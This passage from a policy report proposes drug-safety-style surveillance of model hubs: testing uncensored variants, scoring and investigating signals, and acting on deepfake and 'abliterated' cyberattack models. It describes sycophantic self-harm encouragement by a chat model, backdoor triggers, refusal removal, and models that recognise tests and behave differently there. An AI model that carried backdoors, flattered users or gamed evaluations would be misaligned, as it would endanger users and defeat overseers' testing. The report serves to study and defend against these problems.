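Sokhansanj chose large, recent models from each family instead of drawing a random sample, so the 80.0% is not an estimate for all 8,608 uploads. The unmodified group was also small and varied. One of its five models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The DeepSeek model is a smaller version of the R1-trained Qwen model mentioned earlier, so it is "unmodified" only in the sense that nobody had deliberately removed its refusals.

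The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of requests. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand as complying or not, then measured how often five judges agreed with those labels. Agreement ranged from 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 99.7% for GPT-5. If a judge mistook 30% of refusals for compliance, a model that refused everything would appear to comply with 30% of requests. Before relying on a judge, a hub should check it against a sample of answers labelled by several people, since one person's labels may contain mistakes.

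### How much safety variants lose

Most people who modify models aren't trying to remove refusals. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how safety changed in published variants, using 12,538 prompts from 15 public test sets. One group of models was related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's small chat model. The table shows the difference between each model's safety score and the chat model's.

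| Model | Difference in safety score (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, before chat training | −17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 |
| Version with refusals removed | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 |

The average drop in safety was 4.9 points, but Meta made the chat model from the first model in the table, so that first model never lost any safety training. Excluding it reduces the average drop to 3.1 points, and also excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO reduces it to just over one point. A second group, based on a Qwen model, had no average drop.

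The result for the version with refusals removed is odd, given how compliant such models were in Sokhansanj's tests. The modification may have worked poorly on such a small model, or the test sets may contain many prompts that the original also failed. A hub that ranked variants by this score alone would have put this version among the safer ones.

Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't describe the typical variant. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also found that safety didn't consistently rise or fall across different ways of training a model further. Variants of Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama was the most robust.

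Small differences in safety scores may not show that one model is safer than another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) produced 150 versions of two base models. Scores differed even between versions trained on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed, and they changed with the temperature used in testing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that the conclusion about a version's safety can depend on the test set and the judge. Further training can make a model's answers incoherent, and automated judges are unreliable on such answers.

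A hub should therefore test a variant and its base model more than once, with the same requests, settings and judge. It also needs enough requests. If the base model complies with 10 of 50 requests and the variant with 15, the difference could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 290 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in compliance from 20% to 30%, if the two sets of answers were independent.

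### Testing demos and setting up decoys

Many people use hub models through Spaces, which are demos that run in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether people could use Spaces to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. They had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

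Missing checks would matter less if the models refused harmful requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces. They asked each one to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied after a single plain request.

The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. These Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those (about 655 requests, or 61% of the total) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photograph. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

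A reporting system would probably have received none of this evidence. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. It may not be one, since someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, which would add submissions without adding users. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people submitted the requests.

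A hub would need decoys less because it already runs the servers behind many Spaces. It could tell users that it checks a random sample of requests and publish the totals, although some people would then move elsewhere.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, built a program that looks for Spaces that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It checks whether an edited picture is sexual and still shows the original person's face. Of 55 popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use a framework that lets other programs operate almost any demo built with it, so a hub could test most of them automatically. By August 2026 the program had found several Spaces that can produce NCII, but Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, and they acknowledge that the cutoff for matching faces is arbitrary. The program can also miss pictures that sexualize a clothed person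 and fakes of celebrities made from a name instead of a photograph.

### What testing would cost

Sokhansanj ruled out testing every model of interest, as did Lin, Li and colleagues, who point out that installing a model takes at least ten minutes. That is a serious obstacle for a small research team, but much less of one for a company that hosts millions of models.

Suppose that a machine costs $2 an hour and takes 15 minutes per model, ten to install it and five to answer 300 requests. If the judge costs a tenth of a cent per answer, the cost per model is

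(15 / 60 × $2) + (300 × $0.001) = $0.80

The prices and the five minutes are assumptions, and the table below uses them throughout.

| What the hub tests | Models | Machine hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model once | 3.2 million | 800,000 | $2.6 million |
| A year's additions, at 2,500 a day | 910,000 | 228,000 | $730,000 |
| Models with at least 200 downloads | 430,000 | 107,000 | $340,000 |
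| The 2,875 that Longpre and colleagues identified as most downloaded | 2,875 | 720 | $2,300 |
| A random sample | 3,000 | 750 | $2,400 |

At this rate, all 8,608 of Sokhansanj's uploads would cost about $6,900 and keep one machine busy for 90 days.

These figures could easily be several times too low, because the largest models need many graphics cards at once and image and video models need different tests. A hub could save money by using hashes to avoid testing identical files twice, skipping models that only sort or search text, and loading a base model once to test hundreds of add-ons. Even at ten times the cost, testing the 2,875 most downloaded models would take only $23,000. For a test of the whole hub, checking the flags by hand would add nearly $2 million at $50 an hour if the test were as accurate as the one in the earlier false-alarm example.

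It makes sense to test the most downloaded models first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models, including Wan 2.x. However, people largely share variants of Wan through a few sites such as CivitAI, so tests on one hub would miss many of them. Testing a random sample of models would find few hazardous ones, but it would show whether testing popular models misses a problem. The hub could then test other models when their metadata or a report suggested a reason to.

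### What tests miss

Tests can find only what testers look for, and some harms appear only in particular circumstances. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators outside the company identified this only after release, although OpenAI has far more resources for testing than a hub could devote to any one variant. Tests that use only single requests would be especially likely to miss a companion chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions over several weeks. They would also miss problems caused by a search tool or hidden instructions that someone adds after downloading the model.

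Detecting rare harms takes many more requests. If a model produces a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 ordinary uses, a test with 300 ordinary requests has only a 3% chance of producing it. About 30,000 requests would give a 95% chance, at a cost of roughly $47 per model on the same assumptions. That is far fewer than the 600,000 uses needed for a 95% chance of even one report. But only about three of the 30,000 answers would be harmful, and a judge that was right 99.7% of the time would make around 90 mistakes, so somebody would have to read the flagged answers to find the harmful ones.

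A hidden trigger, often called a backdoor, is harder still to find. Someone can train a model to do something harmful, such as inserting a security flaw into code, only when the input contains a certain phrase. Ordinary test requests won't contain the phrase, so the variant will look the same as its base model however many the hub runs. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people the chance to add such behavior. Reports may not help much either, because victims may never notice the flaw or connect it with the model.

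Models can also behave differently during testing. An uploader who knew the hub's test requests could train a model to refuse those and comply with everything else. A capable model might recognize an artificial request and answer it more cautiously than a real one. The hub should keep some of its requests secret, replace them regularly and, with users' consent, base some on real conversations. This would make cheating harder but wouldn't rule it out.

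The law limits testing for one of the most serious harms, AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* finds that legal risk is discouraging mainstream AI companies from testing whether their models produce it. Without legal protection, a hub would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as an uploader's description or the training data.

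### Whether a hub would still need reports

For harms that a hub already knows about, direct testing is better than counting reports. To find out which coding models will write ransomware, for example, a hub should prompt each one to write it. Testing works even for a variant with ten users, and it can detect abuse that those users would never report. Publicity can't inflate the results, and the base model is a much fairer comparison than the other reports in a database.

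The best argument for keeping reports is that drug regulators have invested heavily in active surveillance and still learn about most new harms from reports. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and most of those used the data to assess a signal from another source. In one European pilot, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from British medical records, closed more than 400 of them and found no new side effects. An earlier review, cited in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, found that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports.

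These figures probably understate what testing could do on a hub. Large networks of health records existed for only part of the period from 1986 to 2019, so regulators had fewer opportunities to use them. More importantly, Sentinel's analysts can only study what has already happened to patients, while a hub can test a model with any request and could have a language model invent new ones. But a person or program would still have to recognize an unfamiliar kind of answer as harmful, and the people affected are often better able to do that.

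This is a stronger argument for reading reports than for calculating ratios from them. The beta-blocker warning began with one published case. On a hub, a single detailed report can let a tester reproduce the problem and then try the same request on every related model. For small variants, that would be far more useful than waiting for a third report. Ratios would still help with the most popular families, which could receive more reports than anyone has time to read. A hub with a limited budget should pay for tests and for people to read reports before paying for more sophisticated statistics.

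## Investigating a signal and acting on it

When a report or test suggests a model is harmful, the hub has to find out whether the problem is real and decide what to do. Drug regulators follow a fixed procedure for this, and a hub could copy much of it. The main differences are that a hub can usually find the cause much faster and that its strongest measures are much less effective.

### How European regulators handle a signal

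The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes the main stages that follow when someone detects a signal.

| Stage | Question | What regulators consider |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the evidence of something new justify more work? | Whether the product information already lists the reaction; the number of cases without duplicates; timing and other possible causes; seriousness |
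| Prioritization | How soon does it need attention? | Severity and reversibility; how many people take the medicine and how vulnerable they are; what happens to patients who stop; whether similar medicines may share the problem |
| Assessment | Did the medicine cause the harm? | All available evidence, including trials, published studies and the company's own data |
| Action | What should change? | Options from routine monitoring to new warnings, further studies or a formal review of the medicine |

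After validation, an expert from one of the member states has 30 days to confirm that the risk committee should assess the signal. The expert can decline if another procedure already covers the problem, or if an earlier review covered it and little has changed since. In a standard assessment, the company then has two months to supply data and the committee has another two to assess them. If a company discovers an urgent problem, it should notify regulators within three working days, and regulators can take protective measures before the assessment is complete.

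A signal most often leads to a change in the product information. Of the 60 signals the committee assessed in 2025, 26 led to such a change and 12 required only routine monitoring, according to the European Medicines Agency. Another 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review. If the committee can't establish a causal link, it calls the signal "refuted", but that conclusion applies only to the evidence available at the time.

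The agency's figures also suggest that a hub would gain little from asking uploaders to search the reports for signals. From 2018 to 2025, companies in a European pilot sent regulators 61 signals they had found in the shared database. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send such notifications. Uploaders would be more useful once staff have found a problem and need to know how the model was trained.

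Validating a report on a hub would be fairly simple. Staff would check that it identifies an actual file, merge duplicates, and look for the problem in the model card and earlier cases. Hugging Face's current reporting process would not help them much. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, someone reporting a model chooses "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" or "other" and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. The uploader and anyone looking for a model that does what the complaint describes can read it, so somebody reporting a sexual fake of herself needs a private form.

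The European time limits would also be too long. If the "1017" in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is its release date, the compressed copy had 1.38 million downloads within about two weeks. At that pace, it would be downloaded roughly 12 million times before a four-month assessment ended.

### Deciding which signals to investigate first

A hub could turn the European criteria into a short scoring table, with "novelty" measured against the base model and "reach" in place of the number of patients. The points below are only a suggestion.

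| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Nuisance, such as garbled answers | Distress, or loss of money or data | Death, serious injury or sexual abuse |
| Novelty | The variant's card already warns of it | Known in the base model, but missing from the variant's card | Not known in the base model |
| Reach | Under 200 downloads | 200 to 100,000 downloads | Over 100,000 downloads, or use in a large hosted service |
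| Credibility | One report without the input | A report with the input, or several unconnected reports | Staff have reproduced the output |
| Relatives | Tested relatives don't share the fault | Nobody has tested them | At least one relative shares it |

Staff might start testing a signal within two working days if it scores seven or more points and within two weeks if it scores four to six. Lower-scoring signals could wait until more evidence arrives. To set the cutoffs, the hub could have experienced reviewers rank a few dozen signals without seeing the scores, then adjust the points until the scores mostly matched the rankings. Reviewers should still be able to overrule the score, since no table can include every relevant factor.

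Simply adding up the points can give too low a priority to models made to abuse someone. For example, an add-on that produces sexual pictures of one schoolgirl and has 30 downloads would get two points for severity, one for a report that includes the input, and one for related models that have not been tested. It would get none for reach, and none for novelty because its model card describes what it does. Its total of four would put it in the two-week queue. Staff should therefore review any harm on the hub's fixed list, like the EMA's, on the same day, whatever its score.

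A report's credibility deserves less weight than it would for drugs, because reports about models are much quicker to check. If a report includes the input and identifies the file, a program can rerun the model before anyone reads the report. A frightening but poorly supported claim about a model may take ten minutes to check, compared with the months it may take for a drug.

The factor in the last row of the table also affects how much work follows. The European committee can extend an inquiry to other medicines in the same class, and a hub should do the same for other models in the same family.

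### Judging what caused the harm

Doctors call stopping a suspected drug "dechallenge" and giving it again "rechallenge". They also look for other explanations for the reaction, such as an illness or another medicine. The WHO system for single cases then puts the link between the drug and the reaction into one of six categories, which Balendran and colleagues list. The table gives each category's rough meaning for a drug and a possible equivalent for a model.

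| Category | Drug | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it faded after stopping and, where tried, returned on restarting | The exact file repeatedly gives the output, and the base model in the same set-up does not |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and it faded after stopping | The exact file gives the output, but there is no base model to compare it with |
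| Possible | Timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain it | The output appears only with other software that nobody has tested separately |
| Unlikely | Timing fits poorly, and another cause is plausible | The file alone never gives the output, but another component explains it |
| Conditional | More information is needed and may arrive | The tester is waiting for the input or settings |
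| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can obtain it | Nothing identifies the model |

The fezolinetant patient's case would likely count as "probable", since no doctor would restart the tablets just to confirm the cause. For models, the categories apply only to the output, not to any injury or loss that followed.

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, its reviewers typically need several cases to support a suspected link between a drug and a harm. They judge the cases with outside experts, using criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include whether the link is strong, whether it recurs in different settings, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, and whether an experiment supports it. Drug reviewers often have to do without an experiment, but a model hub can nearly always run one, so a single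 reproducible case may be enough for a hub.

Testers can also vary the dose, because programs that load an add-on usually let the user set its strength. If an image add-on produces sexual pictures in 0 of 100 attempts at zero strength, 20 of 100 at half strength and 60 of 100 at full strength, the add-on is very probably the cause. Testers can unload and reload it as often as necessary, which is the equivalent of dechallenge and rechallenge.

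For a complete model, a sensible order of tests would be:

1. Run the exact file with the reported input, settings, seed and software.
2. Repeat the input with many different seeds to find out how often the output appears.
3. Give the same input to the parent, in the same set-up.
4. Give it to siblings and to the variant's own descendants.
5. Remove or replace the surrounding software one part at a time.

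Balendran and colleagues recommend the last step for medical AI, which they call ablation studies. Testers should change only one thing at a time. If they switch to the parent model and turn off a search tool together, they won't know which change made the difference.

### An invented signal, from reports to decision

Alder is an invented base model, and Alder-Home is a variant fine-tuned to give household advice. Alder-Home has 40,000 downloads and 30 reports. Five of those reports are about dangerous advice on chemicals, a harm that accounts for 100 of the hub's 20,000 reports. The expected count is 0.15 and the lower limit of the IC is 1.5, so a program flags the pairing of Alder-Home with this harm.

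During validation, a reviewer notices that two reports contain the same screenshot and merges them. This leaves four cases and drops the lower limit to 1.0, still above the threshold. In three cases, the user asked how to remove limescale from a toilet, and Alder-Home recommended mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. In the fourth, someone using a home-assistant app built on Alder-Home asked about bathroom mold and got similar advice.

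The signal gets two points for severity, two for novelty because nobody has reported the problem in Alder, and one each for reach, credibility and untested relatives. The total is seven, so testing starts within two days. The tester gets the limescale answer on the first attempt with the reported seed and settings. The tester then asks each question 200 times in six set-ups, with a new seed each time, and counts the dangerous answers.

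| Set-up | Limescale question | Mold question |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-Home alone | 18 | 0 |
| Alder alone | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed copy of Alder-Home | 16 | 0 |
| A different finetune of Alder | 0 | 0 |
| Alder-Home inside the app | 17 | 62 |
| Alder inside the app | 0 | 58 |

The limescale advice comes from Alder-Home's weights, and the compressed copy inherited it. If Alder and Alder-Home were equally likely to give this answer, the chance of all 18 dangerous answers coming from Alder-Home would be less than 1 in 250,000. Alder might still give the answer occasionally, because a model that gives it up to 1.5% of the time could plausibly produce none in 200 attempts.

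The mold advice comes from the app. Neither model gives it when run on its own, but both give it in about three answers out of ten inside the app. The advice disappears when the tester turns off the app's web search, which had been finding a page that recommends the mixture. Alder-Home is an "innocent bystander", as Fusaroli and colleagues call hydrochlorothiazide in the earlier example about coughing. The result would be less clear if Alder had been given the same page and had warned the user against the mixture. The page would still have supplied the bad advice, but the extra training would have made Alder-Home worse at rejecting it.

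The hub puts a warning on Alder-Home and its compressed copy the same day and sends the uploader the question and the dangerous answers. It doesn't delete the model, because the fault looks accidental and the rest of the advice is useful. The uploader finds the bad recipe in the training data, removes it and trains a new version. That version gives no dangerous answers to the limescale question in 3,000 attempts, which rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. The hub keeps the warning only on the old version. It also tells the app's maker about the web page and moves the fourth case to a record for the app, so it no longer counts against Alder-Home.

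At the prices assumed earlier, the 2,400 answers in the table would cost about $5. Most of the expense would be people's time. The hub would still have a problem because the faulty version had already been downloaded 40,000 times.

### What each action can achieve

A hub has several options short of deletion, and they affect new users and existing copies differently.

| Action | New users | People who already have a copy |
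|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Informs those who read the page | No effect, unless their software checks for warnings |
| Notice to downloaders | No effect | Reaches those whom the hub can contact |
| Restricted access | Makes people identify themselves or meet conditions | No effect |
| Removal from search | Makes the model harder to find by chance | No effect |
| Deletion | Stops downloads from that address | Stops software that fetches the file again each time; saved copies still work |
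| Notice to makers of descendants | Protects users of any descendant that its maker repairs | Reaches makers, who may or may not tell their users |

Warning labels suit accidental faults such as Alder-Home's, but they would be less effective on models than on drugs. Doctors and pharmacists read drug warnings on behalf of patients, whereas many people load a model through a program and never open its page. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a label the hub already has, the "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent and sexual content, which goes in a model card's metadata. An uploader can easily leave out such a tag, so the hub should control safety warnings.

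A notice to downloaders is the only option aimed directly at existing copies. It can't reach people who downloaded the model without logging in or got it from a friend. Restricting access from the start would give the hub a more complete list of people to contact later. If a model was made for abuse, a notice would be a mistake because it would confirm to the people who have the model that it works.

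A better way to reach existing copies would be through the programs that run models. The hub could publish a list of hashes of faulty files, and each program could download the list and compare it with the user's files, much as antivirus software does. Users wouldn't have to tell the hub which models they have. In the invented case, people who still had the old Alder-Home would see the warning the next time they loaded it. The check wouldn't stop people who want the harmful output, since they could turn it off, but most accidental faults affect users who would be glad to know.

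The hub should delete a model that has no acceptable use. Before doing so, it should save the hash and, if the law allows it, a private copy for the investigation. It should also check what depends on the file, because deleting a popular model could break thousands of products that fetch it automatically, including harmless ones. In an urgent case, the hub could pause downloads for a few days while staff run tests. A pause is easy to reverse and does little harm to an innocent uploader.

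Makers of descendants need to hear about a fault even after the hub has deleted the parent model, because their own models may have inherited the fault. The hub can find many descendants through declared links and weight comparisons, and it can send their makers the test for the fault along with the notice. Some makers will have lost interest in their models or won't know how to fix them. If a descendant fails the test and its maker doesn't reply, the hub should put the warning on that model's page.

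### The models of real people from Civitai

Deleting models from one hub can achieve little if users copy them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced a ban on models made to recreate real people's likenesses, after pressure from its payment processors. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that it deleted at least 50,000 of them. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Most depicted female celebrities, and people had used models of this kind to make sexual pictures without consent.

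Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Volunteers already organizing an archive on the chat service Discord used the time to save files, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. A hub should therefore block downloads of abusive models first and let the uploader appeal afterwards.

The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People found the copies through a separate website, where they could look up a model by its old name, its old address or its hash, so removing the copies from the hub's search results would have made no difference. 404 Media traced the copies by entering the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models into that website.

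Hugging Face could have found the same files with that list, since an exact copy keeps its hash. This is the best evidence that hubs should share the hashes of models they remove for abuse. Archivists could change a few weights to alter the hashes, but they would have to do that for every file and rebuild their index. The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, so deletion may have kept many of the others out of circulation. However, volunteers were still uploading when 404 Media published its article, and other copies may have been elsewhere.

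At the time, Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Allowing some of these models can be reasonable. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, for example, and people might want those for satire. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models whose file names made clear that they were for making pornography. One had been on the hub for almost five months and produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager.

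Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked anyone who knew of such content to report it. After Transformer sent the addresses of the models in its article, the company removed some of those models. Others stayed up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15. The accounts that uploaded much of the collection also remained, along with many similar models.

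The company had the models' exact addresses, so the failure was in following up the reports. A drug regulator that confirmed contamination in one batch would check the factory's other batches. The equivalent here was to examine every upload from the same few accounts and search the whole hub for files with matching hashes. Neither step needs new technology, and staff could have started the same day.

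### The cyberattack model that Hugging Face removed

The second case is harder because the models have legitimate uses. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a variant of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its uploader had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration stops a model from refusing requests by disabling a small part of it that largely controls refusals.

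In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that many similar models remained on the hub. In July, it had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". The uploader of the removed model still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted its conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account, dealignai, called its version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said the model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

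The company's written policy doesn't explain the difference either. It promises "immediate action" against content designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. By that wording, dealignai's model looks like at least as clear a violation as the one the company removed. Hugging Face can also act case by case on models outside its listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria or process. Uploaders can complain about a decision by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The EMA, by contrast, publishes its committee's agendas and its recommendations on every signal. If a hub published a sentence or two of reasons for each removal, inconsistent decisions would be much easier to spot.

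Uploaders can also easily evade a rule based on what a model is designed for, because the evidence of design is usually their own description. If the hub removes models advertised for cyberattacks and keeps identical ones that aren't, uploaders will write blander descriptions, as the Civitai archivists did.

It is also uncertain how much the removal achieved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the original GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a skilled attacker gains fairly little from the modified version. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model and limited who could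 use its own model with similar abilities. This signal would get two points in the scoring table because a relative, the official release, shares the fault.

Removing the variant still makes misuse less convenient, because someone with little skill can download a file more easily than modify a very large model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter.

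The case for keeping these models is that refusals also block legitimate work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Researchers who study how refusals work need models with and without them. People who defend computer systems need a model that will discuss attacks in detail, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

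Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but this did not work. Such analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack data, which a model's safeguards can easily misclassify as an attack. Boudier concludes that companies should have an open model ready on their own computers. This is a good argument for open models, but a weaker one for letting anonymous users download versions advertised for attacks.

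Restricted access would preserve most of the research value if somebody vetted the people requesting it. The conditions on the remaining GLM-5.3 variant are unlikely to achieve this, because the person promoting the model also sets its terms. The hub could vet requests itself and accept, for example, people with a university or company address or an established record of security work. Some independent researchers would lose access or have to wait, and an approved user could still leak the file.

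Checking users for all 6,500 models would be excessive, because removing refusals matters much less when a model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and probably few small models on the hub could match that. The hub could therefore test each modified version for compliance and for whether its attacks work, and restrict only those that do well on both. It would make sense to start with the few most capable families and test their official releases too.

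## Who could run the surveillance

A hub that received reports, tested models and decided which to remove would have a conflict of interest, because the models bring it users and revenue. Drug regulators limit such conflicts by dividing the work. The six functions to assign are receiving reports, holding usage data, analysing both, testing products, ordering action and publishing results.

### How drug safety divides the work

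Companies, regulators and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre share these functions for medicines. On a hub, some of them belong to nobody.

| Function | Medicines | Models on a hub today |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Companies and national regulators, which send copies to Uppsala | The hub, mostly in public discussions; incident databases |
| Holding usage data | Companies know their sales; insurers and health services hold patient records | The hub has download logs; hosting companies have request logs |
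| Analysing | Companies, regulators and Uppsala | Nobody does it routinely |
| Testing | Companies, sometimes because a regulator orders a study | Developers, academics and campaign groups |
| Ordering action | Regulators | The hub, under its own terms |
| Publishing | Regulators and Uppsala | Researchers and journalists |

Drug companies do much of the routine surveillance because the law requires it. A company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a reaction that is serious and not already on the label. Babic and colleagues describe a similar rule for medical devices. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk to public health. Companies also investigate complaints about their own products, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But they know the products best, and a regulator can inspect their records and punish them.

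The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run the WHO's drug monitoring program since 1978. It searches the reports that member countries send to VigiBase and tells national regulators what it finds. The Centre has no power over any company, and the regulators decide whether to act.

The drug industry pays for most of this work. Company fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and about nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget. The Uppsala centre supports itself mainly by selling licenses for its dictionary of medicines, largely to drug companies. Critics worry that such funding makes regulators too sympathetic to industry. The risk is smaller when the law sets the fee, because a company can't stop paying after an unwelcome decision. A monitoring body funded by voluntary grants from a model hub would lack that protection.

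Each drug has a company behind it, with staff, money and a license to lose. Most model variants on a hub have no such company, and a hub can't easily supply one. Gailmard and colleagues note that the people who modify models are hard to regulate because they are so numerous and diverse, and mention placing duties on the original developers as one alternative. On a hub, the more natural substitute for the manufacturer is whoever distributes the model or runs it for customers.

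The surveillance would need only modest funding. At the prices assumed earlier, testing a year's new uploads would cost about $730,000. If the tests were as accurate as in the false-alarm example, they would raise about 11,500 flags, enough to occupy six reviewers. Assuming a team of ten at $200,000 each, the total would be $2.7 million a year. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, puts the number of companies using the hub at more than 200,000, so the cost would be about $14 per company. If the tests cost ten times as much, each company's share would be about $47.

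### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Data it could see | Independence | Expertise | Legal power | Funding | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | Every file, download logs, traffic to demos | Poor | Models | Its own terms | Own revenue | Break-in in July 2026 |
| Base-model developers | How they trained the base model | Poor | Their own models | License terms | Own revenue | Varies |
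| A nonprofit database | Public reports | Good | Classifying incidents | None | Grants and volunteers | Limited |
| A body like the CERT Coordination Center | What reporters and companies share | Good | Software flaws | None | Government contract | Long practice at keeping flaws secret |
| A national AI institute | What developers agree to share | Good towards industry, weaker towards ministers | Dangerous capabilities | Usually none | Public budget | Can do classified work |
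| The EU AI Office | Documents from large developers | Good towards industry, weaker towards politicians | General-purpose models | Fines and recalls, for some models | EU budget | Government standard |
| An international centre | What members send | Good if no member dominates | Not yet built | None | Undecided | Not yet built |

The hub has to be involved because nobody else holds every file or can stop a download. But it shouldn't necessarily hold the most sensitive reports. Victims' names and pictures, and prompts that reliably produce weapons instructions, would be an attractive target, and intruders have already broken into Hugging Face's systems once.

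Base-model developers are better suited to providing evidence about a fault than to judging who caused it. They can often say whether the fault could have come from their training data, and they can supply the tests they ran before release. They know much less about variants. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that developers get no feedback after they publish the weights. A developer also has reasons to blame the person who modified its model, and one that sells a closed model has reasons to exaggerate the danger of open ones.

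The AI Incident Database shows that a nonprofit with little money can publish what it chooses, independently of any hub. But it can't compel a hub to hand over a file, and a volunteer project would struggle to guarantee that someone will answer an urgent report in the middle of the night.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a more promising precedent. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US defense research agency DARPA set it up with the university after the Morris worm of 1988, the first large attack to disrupt the internet. The federal government still helps fund it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the center, which contacts the maker. Its policy is normally to publish the flaw after 45 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The center can't fine companies, but the prospect of publication gives them a strong reason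 to respond.

The method would need two changes for models. Many uploaders will never reply, so the center would need an agreement with the hub. Its public notices should also give the file's hash and the type of harm but leave out any dangerous prompt. The center would have to hire people who understand medicine, self-harm and sexual abuse, which are quite different from software flaws.

University groups have done similar work on drugs. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project academics began in 1998. It found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed, and found them faster than the FDA did alone.

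National AI institutes are better able than CERT/CC to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and to compare the results with secret information. But they are small. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Surveillance of one hub at $2.7 million a year would have used more than a quarter of that. An institute should probably take only the few signals that need its expertise. Its priorities can also change with the government, as the US institute's new name suggests.

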